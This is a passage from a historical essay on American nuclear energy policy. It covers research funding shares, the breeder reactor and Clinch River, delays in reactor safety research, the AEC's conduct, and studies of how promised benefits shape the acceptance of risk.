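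The Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018) totals inflation-adjusted federal spending on energy research since 1948. The nuclear figures include fusion. Subtracting spending after 1977 from the total shows how the money was divided from 1948 through 1977, when the promise was strongest.

| Share of federal energy research money | 1948–1977 | 1978–2018 | 1948–2018 |
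|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 72.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% |
| Fossil fuels | 24.1% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Renewables | 2.4% | 17.5% | 12.8% |
| Energy efficiency | 0.6% | 15.6% | 11.0% |
| Electric systems | 0.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% |

Most of the money for research on renewables and efficiency was new, not taken from nuclear research. In 2016 dollars, funding for the two together rose from almost nothing before 1978 to about $1.3 billion a year afterwards, while nuclear research fell from an average of about $1.7 billion a year to $1.4 billion. Nuclear's share halved mainly because the total grew, so the drop is weak evidence that nuclear research had been crowding out the others. The new money came when the energy crises of the 1970s made Congress willing to pay. The government could probably have funded some of this research earlier without cutting the nuclear budget. Officials who expected nuclear power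 to solve the energy problem may have seen no need for it, but cheap oil would have given them the same impression.

The shares also don't show motive. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that the country devoted virtually all its atomic resources to weapons between 1946 and 1952. When the AEC turned to civilian power, it therefore already had laboratories, uranium plants and, by Walker's count, about 135,000 contract workers. It also had a powerful congressional committee devoted solely to atomic energy. Solar power researchers had nothing comparable. Coal companies did have a lobby, which, the Idaho National Laboratory notes, objected to nuclear subsidies for years without stopping them.

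Strauss, who had predicted electricity too cheap to meter, opposed one of the largest civilian nuclear proposals of the 1950s. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield introduced a bill that would have required the AEC to build six large nuclear plants. Gore relied heavily on fear of the Soviet Union, arguing that losing the race for nuclear power would be "catastrophic". Strauss did not want the government to build the plants, and he suspected the Democrats of wanting a government-owned power industry. He fought the bill until the House defeated it by twelve votes.

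In 1962 the AEC made a still broader promise, with little more success. It told President Kennedy in a report that breeder reactors would make the supply of fuel "almost limitless", and that only breeders could "really solve the problem" of energy for future generations. Kennedy did not endorse the report. His national security adviser thought it failed to consider nuclear energy alongside other sources, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had been sceptical from the start. Holl and colleagues found that federal spending on demonstration reactors, which had begun to fall under Eisenhower, kept falling. Kennedy was willing to pay for a crash programme, but he chose space rather than nuclear energy.

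### The Navy's head start

By then the Navy had largely determined which reactors the power industry would build. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan attributes this to increasing returns, the same cycle of early support and falling costs that Joly described. One design can win the market this way even if another would have been better with the same amount of development, which economists call lock-in.

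The light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water, became the standard commercial type. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose it for submarines before studies of the alternatives were complete. When the Eisenhower administration cancelled a reactor for an aircraft carrier, the AEC turned the design into the first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, the main builders of light-water reactors, brought that experience to the civilian market.

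Early cost estimates would not have settled the choice of reactor. Cowan cites a 1954 comparison that estimated the cost of electricity at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from one kind of light-water reactor, 0.65 cents from a breeder, and 1.03 cents from a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. The engineer who compiled the figures thought that even the largest difference might fall within the margin of error.

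Cowan's account of the head start is convincing, but his view that light water was the inferior technology is harder to establish. Heavy-water reactors ran more reliably on average, but Cowan acknowledges that those averages do not allow for differences in regulation, and that light-water reactors in Belgium and Sweden performed extremely well. Rickover had also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine Seawolf, but he replaced it with a water-cooled one after it leaked. He described sodium systems as "expensive to build, complex to operate, susceptible to prolonged shutdown".

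Utilities ordered light-water reactors because they expected them to produce electricity at a competitive price, not to end famine. In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey company a complete plant for a fixed price, adjustable only for inflation, and the company calculated that the plant would become cheaper to run than a conventional one within five years of opening. Within four years of that offer, utilities had ordered 75 nuclear plants. Many of those orders also depended on hopeful forecasts of the price of electricity from a particular reactor.

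### The case for the breeder

The orders meant that hundreds of light-water reactors, which consume uranium-235, might use up the cheap uranium within decades. The AEC later wrote that this demand gave the breeder an urgency it had previously lacked. In 1965 the AEC made the liquid-metal fast breeder its top priority in reactor development, and by 1967 it was the AEC's largest civilian power programme. The hope of unlimited energy was about twenty years old by then, so it alone cannot explain the timing.

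In 1969 the AEC tried to show that the research would pay for itself. Its analysts used a computer model to find the cheapest way to meet American electricity demand from 1970 to 2020, with and without breeders. In the case they considered most probable, breeders came on the market in 1984, uranium became more expensive, and the country saved $207 billion. They then discounted future savings by 7% a year, so a dollar saved in 2020 was worth about three cents in 1970. On that basis the savings came to $9.1 billion and the research cost $2.5 billion, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

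Milton Shaw, the AEC's director of reactor development, opened the analysis by promising "virtually unlimited energy" to raise the standard of living. The analysts also mentioned desalination and the agro-industrial complexes that Weinberg was promoting, but their ratio counted only savings on electricity. The broad promise may have made the programme more attractive to Congress, but the AEC's formal case did not depend on it.

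The analysts also calculated the opportunity cost of delay as $6 billion to $13 billion in undiscounted benefits for each year lost, depending on the price of uranium. They acknowledged that their results depended heavily on their assumptions. With a discount rate above 7%, the research cost more than it saved in some cases.

Cochran and colleagues call the assumptions behind this and two later AEC analyses unrealistic. In 1974 the AEC projected that the United States would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, but it had only about 100. The projected reactors would have produced roughly four times as much electricity as Americans used that year. Because demand for uranium was so much lower than projected, the country had far less reason to breed fuel.

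The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, which studies the spread of nuclear weapons, attributes the interest in breeder reactors to unwarranted fears of uranium scarcity. That explanation fits the timing better than the promise of unlimited energy does. But the two explanations are hard to separate completely, since Weinberg suspected that people worried about an energy shortage partly because nuclear power offered a solution.

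Crowding out was clearest within nuclear research. From 1965 to 1969, Weinberg's laboratory at Oak Ridge ran a small reactor whose fuel was dissolved in molten salt, a design that could also lead to a breeder. In 1972 the laboratory asked for $350 million over eleven years to develop it. The AEC refused, partly because it wanted fewer competing designs and expected this one to breed less fuel. It told Oak Ridge to stop work in 1973, allowed it to resume a year later, and then rejected a larger proposal. The work ended in 1976. The liquid-metal programme, which also drew money away from safety research on ordinary reactors, cost $481 million in the 1975 fiscal year alone. Since both designs offered almost unlimited fuel, that promise cannot explain why the liquid-metal programme received so much more money.

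### Clinch River

In June 1971 President Nixon committed the government to demonstrating a liquid-metal breeder by 1980. The only commercial breeder in the country, the Fermi plant near Detroit, had recently reopened after four years of repairs. It generated 3.4% of its potential output that year and closed in 1972. The AEC nevertheless went ahead with a larger demonstration plant on the Clinch River in Tennessee, whose estimated cost rose from $699 million to $1.7 billion by 1974.

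President Carter tried to end the project in 1977, partly because of the risk of nuclear proliferation. Plutonium can fuel bombs as well as reactors, and India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 using plutonium it had separated with American help. The GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) also lists the reduced need for breeders and the plant's cost, small size and obsolete design among Carter's reasons. Carter called the project "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary" (*Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, American Presidency Project). Congress kept paying for it, and President Reagan restarted the licensing process in 1981.

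The Cleveland utility president's objection proved important. Until 1975, planners had assumed that breeders would eventually cost no more to build than light-water reactors. A 1977 estimate put breeders' construction costs permanently 25 to 75% higher. A 1982 study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited by Cochran and colleagues, found that uranium would have to become nearly eighteen times as expensive before breeders broke even. Many conservative groups turned against the project. Congress cut off its funding in October 1983, after about $1.7 billion had been spent on a plant that was by then estimated to cost more than $4 billion.

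Competing energy research did not receive the breeder's budget after the breeder was cancelled. Total federal spending on energy research had peaked at about $8.6 billion in 1979, in 2016 dollars, and fell to about $2 billion a year by the late 1990s. If the breeder had been the main obstacle to other energy research, that research should have benefited more from the cancellation.

Nuclear power became a large source of low-carbon electricity, even though the United States never developed a commercial breeder industry. It supplied about 20% of American electricity in 2008 and now supplies a little under a tenth of the world's. Nearly all of it comes from ordinary reactors, mostly light-water ones. In 1962 the AEC told Kennedy that these reactors could not meet the country's long-term energy needs without breeders.

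## Why did reactor safety research fall behind reactor building?

While breeders remained experimental, American utilities were ordering light-water reactors faster than anyone could test their safety equipment. In 1966 Consolidated Edison wanted to build a 916-megawatt reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, three times as large as the one already there. Engineers had to judge its safety partly by extrapolating from small experiments. The AEC was responsible for checking their judgement but also wanted the reactor built.

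In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the conflicting duties of making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. AEC officials knew a bad accident could destroy the industry, so they did not think they were choosing growth over safety. But they worried at least as much about rules that would discourage investors. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

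The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A company could start building once it had given "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and it received an operating licence after the AEC had checked the finished plant. Construction could therefore begin before researchers had answered all the safety questions. If the answers weren't ready when the plant was finished, the AEC would have to choose between delaying an expensive plant and licensing it without them.

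In 1956 the AEC stretched this arrangement to approve the Fermi breeder near Detroit. Its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reported that they could not yet give assurance that the reactor would be safe at that site, but the commissioners granted a permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily do so, but made an opportunity-cost argument that waiting "might delay a very important program". He also thought the company would very probably answer the experts' questions, so he may have believed that the danger was small rather than that the breeder was worth a large one.

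Some of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted in October 1966 after two pieces of zirconium broke loose and blocked the flow of sodium coolant. The designers had added the zirconium as a safety feature, to disperse molten fuel in an accident. The melting did not seriously threaten the public.

### What emergency cooling has to do

In a light-water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water turns to steam and rushes out, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. The Idaho National Laboratory explains that the chain reaction then stops by itself because steam is not dense enough to slow the neutrons. But the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep giving off heat as they decay, and operators cannot turn this decay heat off. It is about 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power at first and falls to around 1% within a few hours.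 In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, it starts at roughly 200 megawatts.

Without cooling water, a reactor's fuel would melt and could then melt through the steel vessel and the concrete below, which engineers called the "China syndrome." Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. Manufacturers then made reactors much larger without enlarging the containment buildings in proportion. By 1966 the safeguards committee doubted that a large plant's containment would survive a melted core, so protecting the public depended on keeping the core from melting.

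The emergency core cooling system cools the fuel by spraying water onto it or flooding it from below. It has to work quickly because the fuel sits in long zirconium tubes, and very hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases more heat, produces hydrogen that can explode, and makes the tubes brittle. If the tubes shatter, the core collapses into a heap that water can't circulate through, so emergency water that arrives later may be useless.

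The tubes' safe temperature limit was uncertain. Manufacturers claimed that the tubes would hold at up to 2,700°F. In early 1971, however, researchers at Oak Ridge reported that the tubes became significantly more brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, and after thirty-five minutes at only 1,950°F. They also found that hot tubes might swell by more than 100% and block the flow of water. Industry tests had found swelling of no more than 60%.

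In 1966 the safeguards committee wanted to raise the problem publicly and drafted a letter calling for a vigorous research programme to produce better protection within two years. The commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back because they feared that the public would misunderstand it and that it would harm the industry. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, proposed a task force instead, and the committee agreed over the protests of some members. In October 1967 the task force, half of whose members came from industry, acknowledged that containment might fail after a meltdown but judged that existing emergency cooling would prevent one. The AEC published the task force's report with a press release that gave no indication of its findings.

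### The test reactor that kept slipping

The AEC's main hope for better evidence was a small reactor in Idaho called LOFT, for Loss-of-Fluid Test. Researchers would break one of its pipes on purpose and watch what happened. The expected date of the main test kept moving:

| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel |
|---|---|
| January 1964 | Winter of 1968 |
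| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| 1967 | May to December 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |

The test took place in December 1978. By then, dozens of the reactors it was meant to inform were already running.

In his history of the AEC's regulators, Walker gives several causes for the project's delay. The original plan was to let the core melt, but in 1967, with containment in doubt, the AEC decided it was more important to find out whether emergency cooling would prevent melting. Nearly everyone involved thought the change was right, but the redesign practically stopped construction for two years. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, also managed the work badly and failed to recruit the engineers it needed. Milton Shaw, the AEC's director of reactor development, complained in July 1968 that Phillips's failings had become "even more serious", and another company soon took over.

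Shaw caused some of the delay in safety research results by insisting that LOFT meet strict quality standards. His reasons were sensible. He wanted to keep faulty parts from spoiling experiments and to learn which standards commercial plants should follow. Phillips objected that this would mean "extensive redesign" of a reactor whose purpose was to have an accident.

These causes have little to do with the promise of unlimited energy. The schedule had already slipped by the summer of 1965, when the safety budget was growing.

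### Where the safety money went

The AEC's spending on reactor safety research rose from about $24 million in fiscal 1963 to an estimated $35.4 million in 1966. Its spending on safety research for light-water reactors, the type utilities were buying, then fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year from 1968 to 1971. Utilities ordered a hundred light-water plants between 1965 and 1970, according to the Idaho National Laboratory.

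The cuts to safety research began when spending on the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes left the Bureau of the Budget looking for savings elsewhere. In 1967 the Bureau asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) why safety research should cost more each year when the AEC was licensing "substantial numbers" of reactors that it had judged to be safe. The AEC replied that it had mostly given permission to build reactors, not to operate them, and that it still had many safety issues to resolve before it could license many plants to operate.

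In the same reply, the AEC predicted that light-water research would soon become much cheaper, leaving most of the money for breeders. It repeated the promise of virtually unlimited energy from breeders in a request for more safety money. The bureau refused the increase.

Shaw then had to divide a smaller budget than he had requested. The commissioners and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were pressing him for progress on the breeder, which needed its own safety research. He cut light-water research and spent $5.2 million on breeder safety in fiscal year 1969 and $7 million in 1970.

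These sums are small, but they came from a small budget. Light-water research had lost at least $7 million a year, so the move to breeder safety could account for most of the loss, or about half if the earlier budget was closer to $35 million. These are upper estimates, because the AEC may already have been funding some breeder safety work in the mid-1960s. Shaw was still paying for safety research, but he was funding work on a reactor type that utilities were not yet ordering at the expense of work on the type they were building.

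The breeder's promise therefore explains much about which research Shaw cut, but not why he had to cut anything. Supporters promised unlimited energy just as confidently between 1963 and 1966, yet safety spending rose by almost half in those years. If Congress had cancelled the breeder in 1967, light-water researchers would probably have kept several million dollars a year and finished more of their smaller experiments, but LOFT would still have been years late.

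Accounts differ on whether the breeder took money from LOFT. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, some people in Idaho thought Shaw was robbing the project, and Walker and Wellock also write that the AEC diverted money from it. In Walker's more detailed history, LOFT's budget rose slowly while construction costs also rose, and the clearest damage was to other programmes, where the AEC suspended or ended tests and its contractor laid off researchers. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* blames Shaw's concentration on the breeder for lasting harm to safety. That criticism fits the cuts to the smaller programmes better than LOFT.

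Confidence that the plants were already safe probably mattered more than the breeder or the war. In 1965 the AEC set up a steering committee to decide which safety experiments should come first. It met fourteen times in four months and never decided, partly because its members did not think it was urgent. The commissioners showed little interest in the committee's work and seemed to value safety research mainly as a way to get reactors into cities.

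Manufacturers went further and doubted that much of the research was necessary. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on safety, said that researchers could not simulate the sudden, complete pipe break they were studying "because things don't break that way". The companies declined to pay for more of the research, arguing that the AEC had raised the questions and should pay for the answers. They were at least as dismissive of safety research as anyone at the AEC who believed in the promise of unlimited energy, even though their business did not depend on that promise.

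The AEC's regulatory staff most wanted the results of safety research, but they did not control a research budget. They depended on Shaw's division, whose main task was to develop reactors. When the staff asked for a study of designs that could withstand a meltdown even if emergency cooling failed, Shaw's division ignored the request.

### The nine-inch core

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small experiments, called "semiscale" tests, to help prepare for LOFT. The core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and contained electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The researchers heated it, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water.

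Almost none of the emergency water reached the core. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked it, and about 90% flowed out through the break that had caused the accident. The contractor reported in February 1971 that the tests showed "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

The apparatus differed from a real reactor in ways that made this failure more likely. It had one loop of water piping, while commercial plants had two to four. In a real plant, emergency water might reach the core through an unbroken loop, but in the model it could easily bypass the core and flow out of the break. The vessel's size and internal channels were also different.

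The tests were therefore weak evidence that emergency cooling would fail in a power station, but much stronger evidence against the calculations engineers were using to show it would work, because nobody had predicted the result. If the methods were wrong about a simple tank in Idaho, people had less reason to trust them for a reactor sixteen times as tall that no one could test. One of the scientists said he was fairly sure the water would flood a real core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

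The budget cuts made it harder to find out. "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" asked Stephen Hanauer, who led the regulators' investigation. He had learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT would lose their jobs within months unless more money arrived. The contractor had already dismantled the test apparatus to build a better one, and there was no money to reassemble it.

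The AEC tried to keep the results private while it decided what to do. It did not tell the Joint Committee, although the law required it to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Its main worry was licensing. Five plants were ready for a decision, dozens more were waiting, some regions were short of electricity, and opponents of nuclear power were already questioning emergency cooling at hearings. The AEC also kept quiet because Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. When Nixon asked about reactor safety at a cabinet meeting on 13 April 1971, Seaborg assured him that the probability of an accident was "so small it's difficult to estimate", although the AEC had no satisfactory method of estimating it.

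Two members of the Joint Committee heard about the tests while visiting Idaho, and the Washington Post put the story on its front page on 26 May. Seaborg had meanwhile telephoned the budget office to ask for safety money "on a crash basis". The office offered $2 million, but George Kavanagh, Shaw's superior at the AEC, thought the programme needed another $30 million or $40 million.

### From the interim rules to the hearings

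In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling without waiting for Hanauer's group to finish. A company had to show by calculation that, in a loss-of-coolant accident, its fuel tubes would stay below 2,300°F and no more than 1% of the zirconium would react with water or steam. Because of the semiscale tests, it also had to assume that all the emergency water injected while the reactor was emptying, a quarter to a third of the supply, would be lost. The rules took effect immediately, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), and the AEC justified them partly by those tests.

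To meet the limits, some plants had to run at lower power. The estimated reduction in peak output was 2% at Indian Point and 7 or 8% at two reactors in Florida. The industry strongly opposed such reductions, but they were a fairly inexpensive precaution. The AEC could have required them while it waited for better evidence, starting in 1967, when its own task force reported that containment might fail.

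The rules did not reassure many people. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, passed on his staff's concern that their measurements suggested tubes could become brittle even below 2,300°F. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to protest against the misuse of technology, said that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" and called for a halt to new operating licences. Its report contained no new technical information, but it was easy to understand and received national television coverage. In December 1971 the board considering Indian Point's operating licence said it did not have enough information to grant one.

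The AEC held national hearings to avoid arguing the same points at every plant. The hearings took up 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC's own experts disagreed about whether the interim rules were adequate. The final rules made only small but important changes, which suggests that the interim rules were a reasonable first attempt and that the AEC's secrecy and haste had damaged its reputation more than the rules had.

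Dixy Lee Ray, who became chairman in 1973, took light-water safety research away from Shaw's division and pushed for much more money for it. For the first time since the cuts, the manager of that research did not also have to attend to breeder reactors.

### Weinberg's dismissal

Alvin Weinberg, who had promoted nuclear energy as a technological fix for hunger and scarcity, lost his job during these disputes. Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the AEC, told him in 1972 that he was fired, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2008). He took a year's leave and formally resigned in December 1973. The academy writes that his growing concerns about reactor safety had put him at odds with the AEC, and Physics Today's *Alvin Martin Weinberg* states that he lost his post because of them.

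Weinberg remembered a more complicated quarrel. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's interview *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995), he said that Shaw was single-mindedly committed to the Clinch River breeder. Weinberg said he preferred the molten-salt reactor because it was safer. He had also been working with two senators to turn Oak Ridge into a national environmental laboratory. Chet Holifield, the most powerful supporter of nuclear energy in Congress, "blew his stack" when he heard about it. Weinberg agreed that Shaw and Holifield had wanted him fired, but credited Holifield with obtaining millions of dollars for research.

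Weinberg's case fits poorly with the theory that belief in unlimited energy leads people to neglect safety. He believed in it as strongly as Shaw did, and hoped to extract uranium from granite and seawater if the good ores ran out. Yet he pressed for safer reactors and argued that one agency should not both promote and regulate them. The two men differed mainly in which reactor they favoured and how urgent they thought the safety problems were, and less in what they expected from nuclear energy.

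### The end of the AEC

Critics had complained for years that the AEC could not regulate an industry it was trying to build. Congress split the AEC in 1974, but the immediate reason was the Arab oil embargo. Nixon asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably license them faster. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) lists Holifield as the bill's sponsor.

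President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The two agencies that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and reactor development. Regulators could now judge a plant without answering to commissioners who also wanted it built.

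That year a group of physicists, paid by the former AEC and the National Science Foundation, reviewed the safety of light-water reactors. The American Institute of Physics reported that they found no basis for "substantial short-range concern". They also thought a major accident would probably harm more people than experts had supposed, and recommended a greatly expanded research programme.

In March 1979, three months after LOFT's first test with nuclear fuel, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and about half of the core melted. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced its flow to a trickle. Rockwell had been partly right that researchers were concentrating on the wrong accident. But the manufacturers had used that argument to resist research in general, without proposing any study of stuck valves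 or operator error.

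## Does a promise of great benefit make people accept more danger?

The officials and manufacturers who let reactor safety research fall behind mostly thought the plants were already safe. Someone who believed in unlimited energy could instead have admitted that a reactor was dangerous and decided that the energy was worth the risk.

Suppose that a gamble brings a gain *G* if it succeeds and a loss *L* if it fails, and that it fails with probability *p*. On average it brings (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is above zero as long as *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is 1, the limit is about 9% for a gain of 0.1, 50% for a gain of 1 and 90% for a gain of 9. A promise to solve everything raises *G*, so it raises the limit too. (The limit of *B*/*H* given earlier was for a project that delivers its benefit even if the harm occurs. Here failure brings the loss and no gain.)

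Few people would take a nine-in-ten chance of disaster for any prize, and the formula leaves out some good reasons for refusing. It treats a loss that nobody can recover from like any other loss, and it compares the gamble with doing nothing rather than with waiting for better odds. It also assumes that the same people receive the gain and suffer the loss. Suppose that *G* is 1 and *L* is 9, so the limit is 10%. If the law makes a company pay only 1 of the 9, the company's own limit rises to 50%, even though the promised benefit and the danger are unchanged.

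### Starr's accident figures

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used national accident records to estimate how much risk Americans accepted in return for a benefit. He compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and the death rates of activities such as driving and flying with the estimated monetary value of each activity. His results suggested that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, "real or imagined". They also suggested that people accepted about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose than from those imposed on them.

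Under Starr's cube rule, people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit, and a thousand times the risk for ten times the benefit. But when risks are small, the break-even limit is close to *G*/*L*, so twice the benefit justifies only about twice the risk. If Starr was right, people respond to benefits much more strongly than the break-even calculation justifies.

However, Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, could not reproduce the cube from his data:

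| Starr's data | Starr's estimate: risk rises with | Otway and Cohen's estimate: risk rises with |
|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages | the cube of the benefit | the benefit itself |
| Voluntary activities | the cube | the power of 1.8 |
| Involuntary activities | the cube | about the sixth power |

Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour from the miners' pay as the ordinary wage for the work and counted only the rest as payment for danger. The curve for involuntary risks had just four points, and Starr had not measured any benefit for one of them, natural hazards, which left three. He had valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. With so few points, moving one that far can change the whole curve. Otway and Cohen still thought that perceived benefits affected the risks people took, but doubted that any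 simple formula described how. Other writers often cited Starr's results without the cautions he had attached to them.

A more basic weakness of accident records is that they count deaths without showing what people knew about the risks or agreed to. When psychologists later asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to judge 30 activities and technologies, the members generally thought the existing risks were too high. How risky they judged an activity to be had little systematic relationship to how beneficial they thought it was. A society can evidently live with a risk for years even if most people don't think the benefits justify it.

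### When benefits make danger look smaller

Experiments can test the effect of a promise more directly. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, by Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson (2000), examines why people tend to judge that a technology with large benefits has small risks. This is puzzling because one might expect dangerous technologies to stay in use only if their benefits are large. The researchers suspected that people derive both judgments from a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

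In the first experiment, some participants had to judge risks and benefits under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the link between high benefit and low risk became stronger. In the second, participants rated nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives before and after reading a short text that described either the benefit or the risk as high or low. The texts about benefits gave no information about risks, yet people who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk.

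Emir Efendić and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with larger samples in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. They give the original correlation between judged risk and judged benefit as −0.74, with a wide margin of error (−0.92 to −0.30). They again found a strong negative relationship, but reading that a technology had *low* benefits did not make people think it riskier. They found stronger support for the effect most relevant to grand promises, that praising a technology's benefits makes it seem less dangerous.

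A promise of great benefit therefore raises the highest *p* that a person should accept, and it may also lower the person's estimate of *p*. Only the first effect is a change in risk tolerance. Someone affected in the second way would sincerely deny taking a large risk for a large reward, because they would believe the risk was small. However, these participants were answering questionnaires about familiar technologies, and their answers did not expose them to the risks.

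### The accident estimate and the liability cap

American officials had to make such a decision in 1957. Private companies wanted to build reactors but could not fully insure them. As Mazuzan and Walker recount in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), insurers had offered a little over $60 million of cover for each plant, about four times as much as they had ever provided to another American industry. Nobody knew whether that was enough, so the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the Atomic Energy Commission to estimate the damage from a severe accident.

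In March 1957, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory produced a report, usually called WASH-740, that estimated the harm a major reactor accident could cause. They considered a reactor of 100 to 200 electrical megawatts about thirty miles from a large city. In their worst case, half of its radioactive fission products escaped into the air. Depending on the weather and the size of the particles, this would kill up to 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause up to $7 billion of damage.

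The report had much less evidence for the probability of a large release. Some experts refused to estimate it, and the others put it at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The report warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Assuming the most pessimistic figure, a hundred reactors in operation and 3,000 deaths per accident, the average would be three deaths a year. For one American, that came to about one chance in 50 million each year, compared with one in 5,000 of dying in a car accident.

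The Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed that September, added $500 million of government cover to the private insurance and limited the companies' liability to the total. The AEC had originally asked for unlimited cover. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested the $500 million in 1956 because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Congress kept that figure after the Brookhaven report, although the total of about $560 million would pay for only 8% of the worst-case damage. Congress could vote more money after an accident but was not required to.

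Those who knew the industry best were unwilling to carry the risk themselves. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that without the law his company would stop work on the Dresden reactor in Illinois. Willis Gale of Commonwealth Edison, which was buying the reactor, argued that nuclear power was in everyone's interest, so the whole country should carry the risk through the federal government. This could spread the financial cost of an accident among taxpayers, but not the risk of death or injury, which only people living downwind faced.

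Gale used the promised benefit to justify the risk, but most supporters of the law argued that an accident was unlikely. They described nuclear power as a new industry that needed insurance, and seldom as a cure for hunger or poverty. Chet Holifield, who had as much faith in nuclear power as anyone in Congress, voted against the bill in committee. In 1956 he had objected to taking "blind risks with human lives" and proposed building reactors at isolated government sites instead. The House struggled to keep enough members present to debate the bill, then passed it on a voice vote.

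By March 1962 the indemnity programme covered 61 reactor licensees, only 20 of them private organizations, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1962). Most of the others were universities and similar institutions, for which the government covered only damage above the first $250,000. An Atomic Energy Commission official said "We have no answer to that question" when the chairman asked how the agency would decide which claims to pay if a university claimed legal immunity for the first $250,000.

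### Harbours dug with nuclear explosions

In 1957 the AEC also began Project Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for civilian work such as digging canals and releasing natural gas from rock. Its best-known plan, Project Chariot, was to blast a harbour at Cape Thompson in north-western Alaska. Dan O'Neill's history *The Firecracker Boys* (1994) describes how the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory promoted the plan from 1958. The first design would have used bombs totalling 2.4 megatons, about 160 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

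The benefit was doubtful from the start. Teller said the harbour would let Alaska export coal and minerals, but ice would close it for most of the year and there was no railway to bring the coal. When local business leaders pointed this out, the AEC began to present Chariot mainly as an experiment and reduced the size of the explosions. The formula cannot justify keeping a dangerous project that has lost most of its expected benefit. The laboratory evidently wanted the explosion for other reasons. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman when Plowshare began, hoped that peaceful explosions would make world opinion more favourable to weapons tests.

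Most of the people who would have lived with the fallout were Inupiat from Point Hope, a village about thirty miles from the site. The village council voted against the project in 1959. AEC representatives assured the villagers that the explosions would not harm them, but biologists hired for the AEC's own environmental studies saw a danger in the villagers' food. Lichens collect radioactive dust from the air, caribou eat lichens, and the villagers ate caribou. The AEC shelved Chariot in 1962.

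In July 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission set off a 104-kiloton explosion called Sedan in Nevada as part of Plowshare, its programme to develop peaceful uses for nuclear explosives. The blast made a crater about 1,280 feet wide and sent radioactive dust across several states. The people downwind had not agreed to it. Plowshare carried out 27 nuclear tests by 1973 but never dug a harbour, one of the uses it had proposed.

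### A reactor in Queens

In December 1962 the Consolidated Edison Company asked to build a 1,000-megawatt reactor at Ravenswood in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. It would have been the largest power reactor in the world. About 28,000 people lived or worked within half a mile of the site by day, and five million within five miles. The Atomic Energy Commission's sample calculation for a reactor of that power gave a minimum distance of 21.5 miles to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people.

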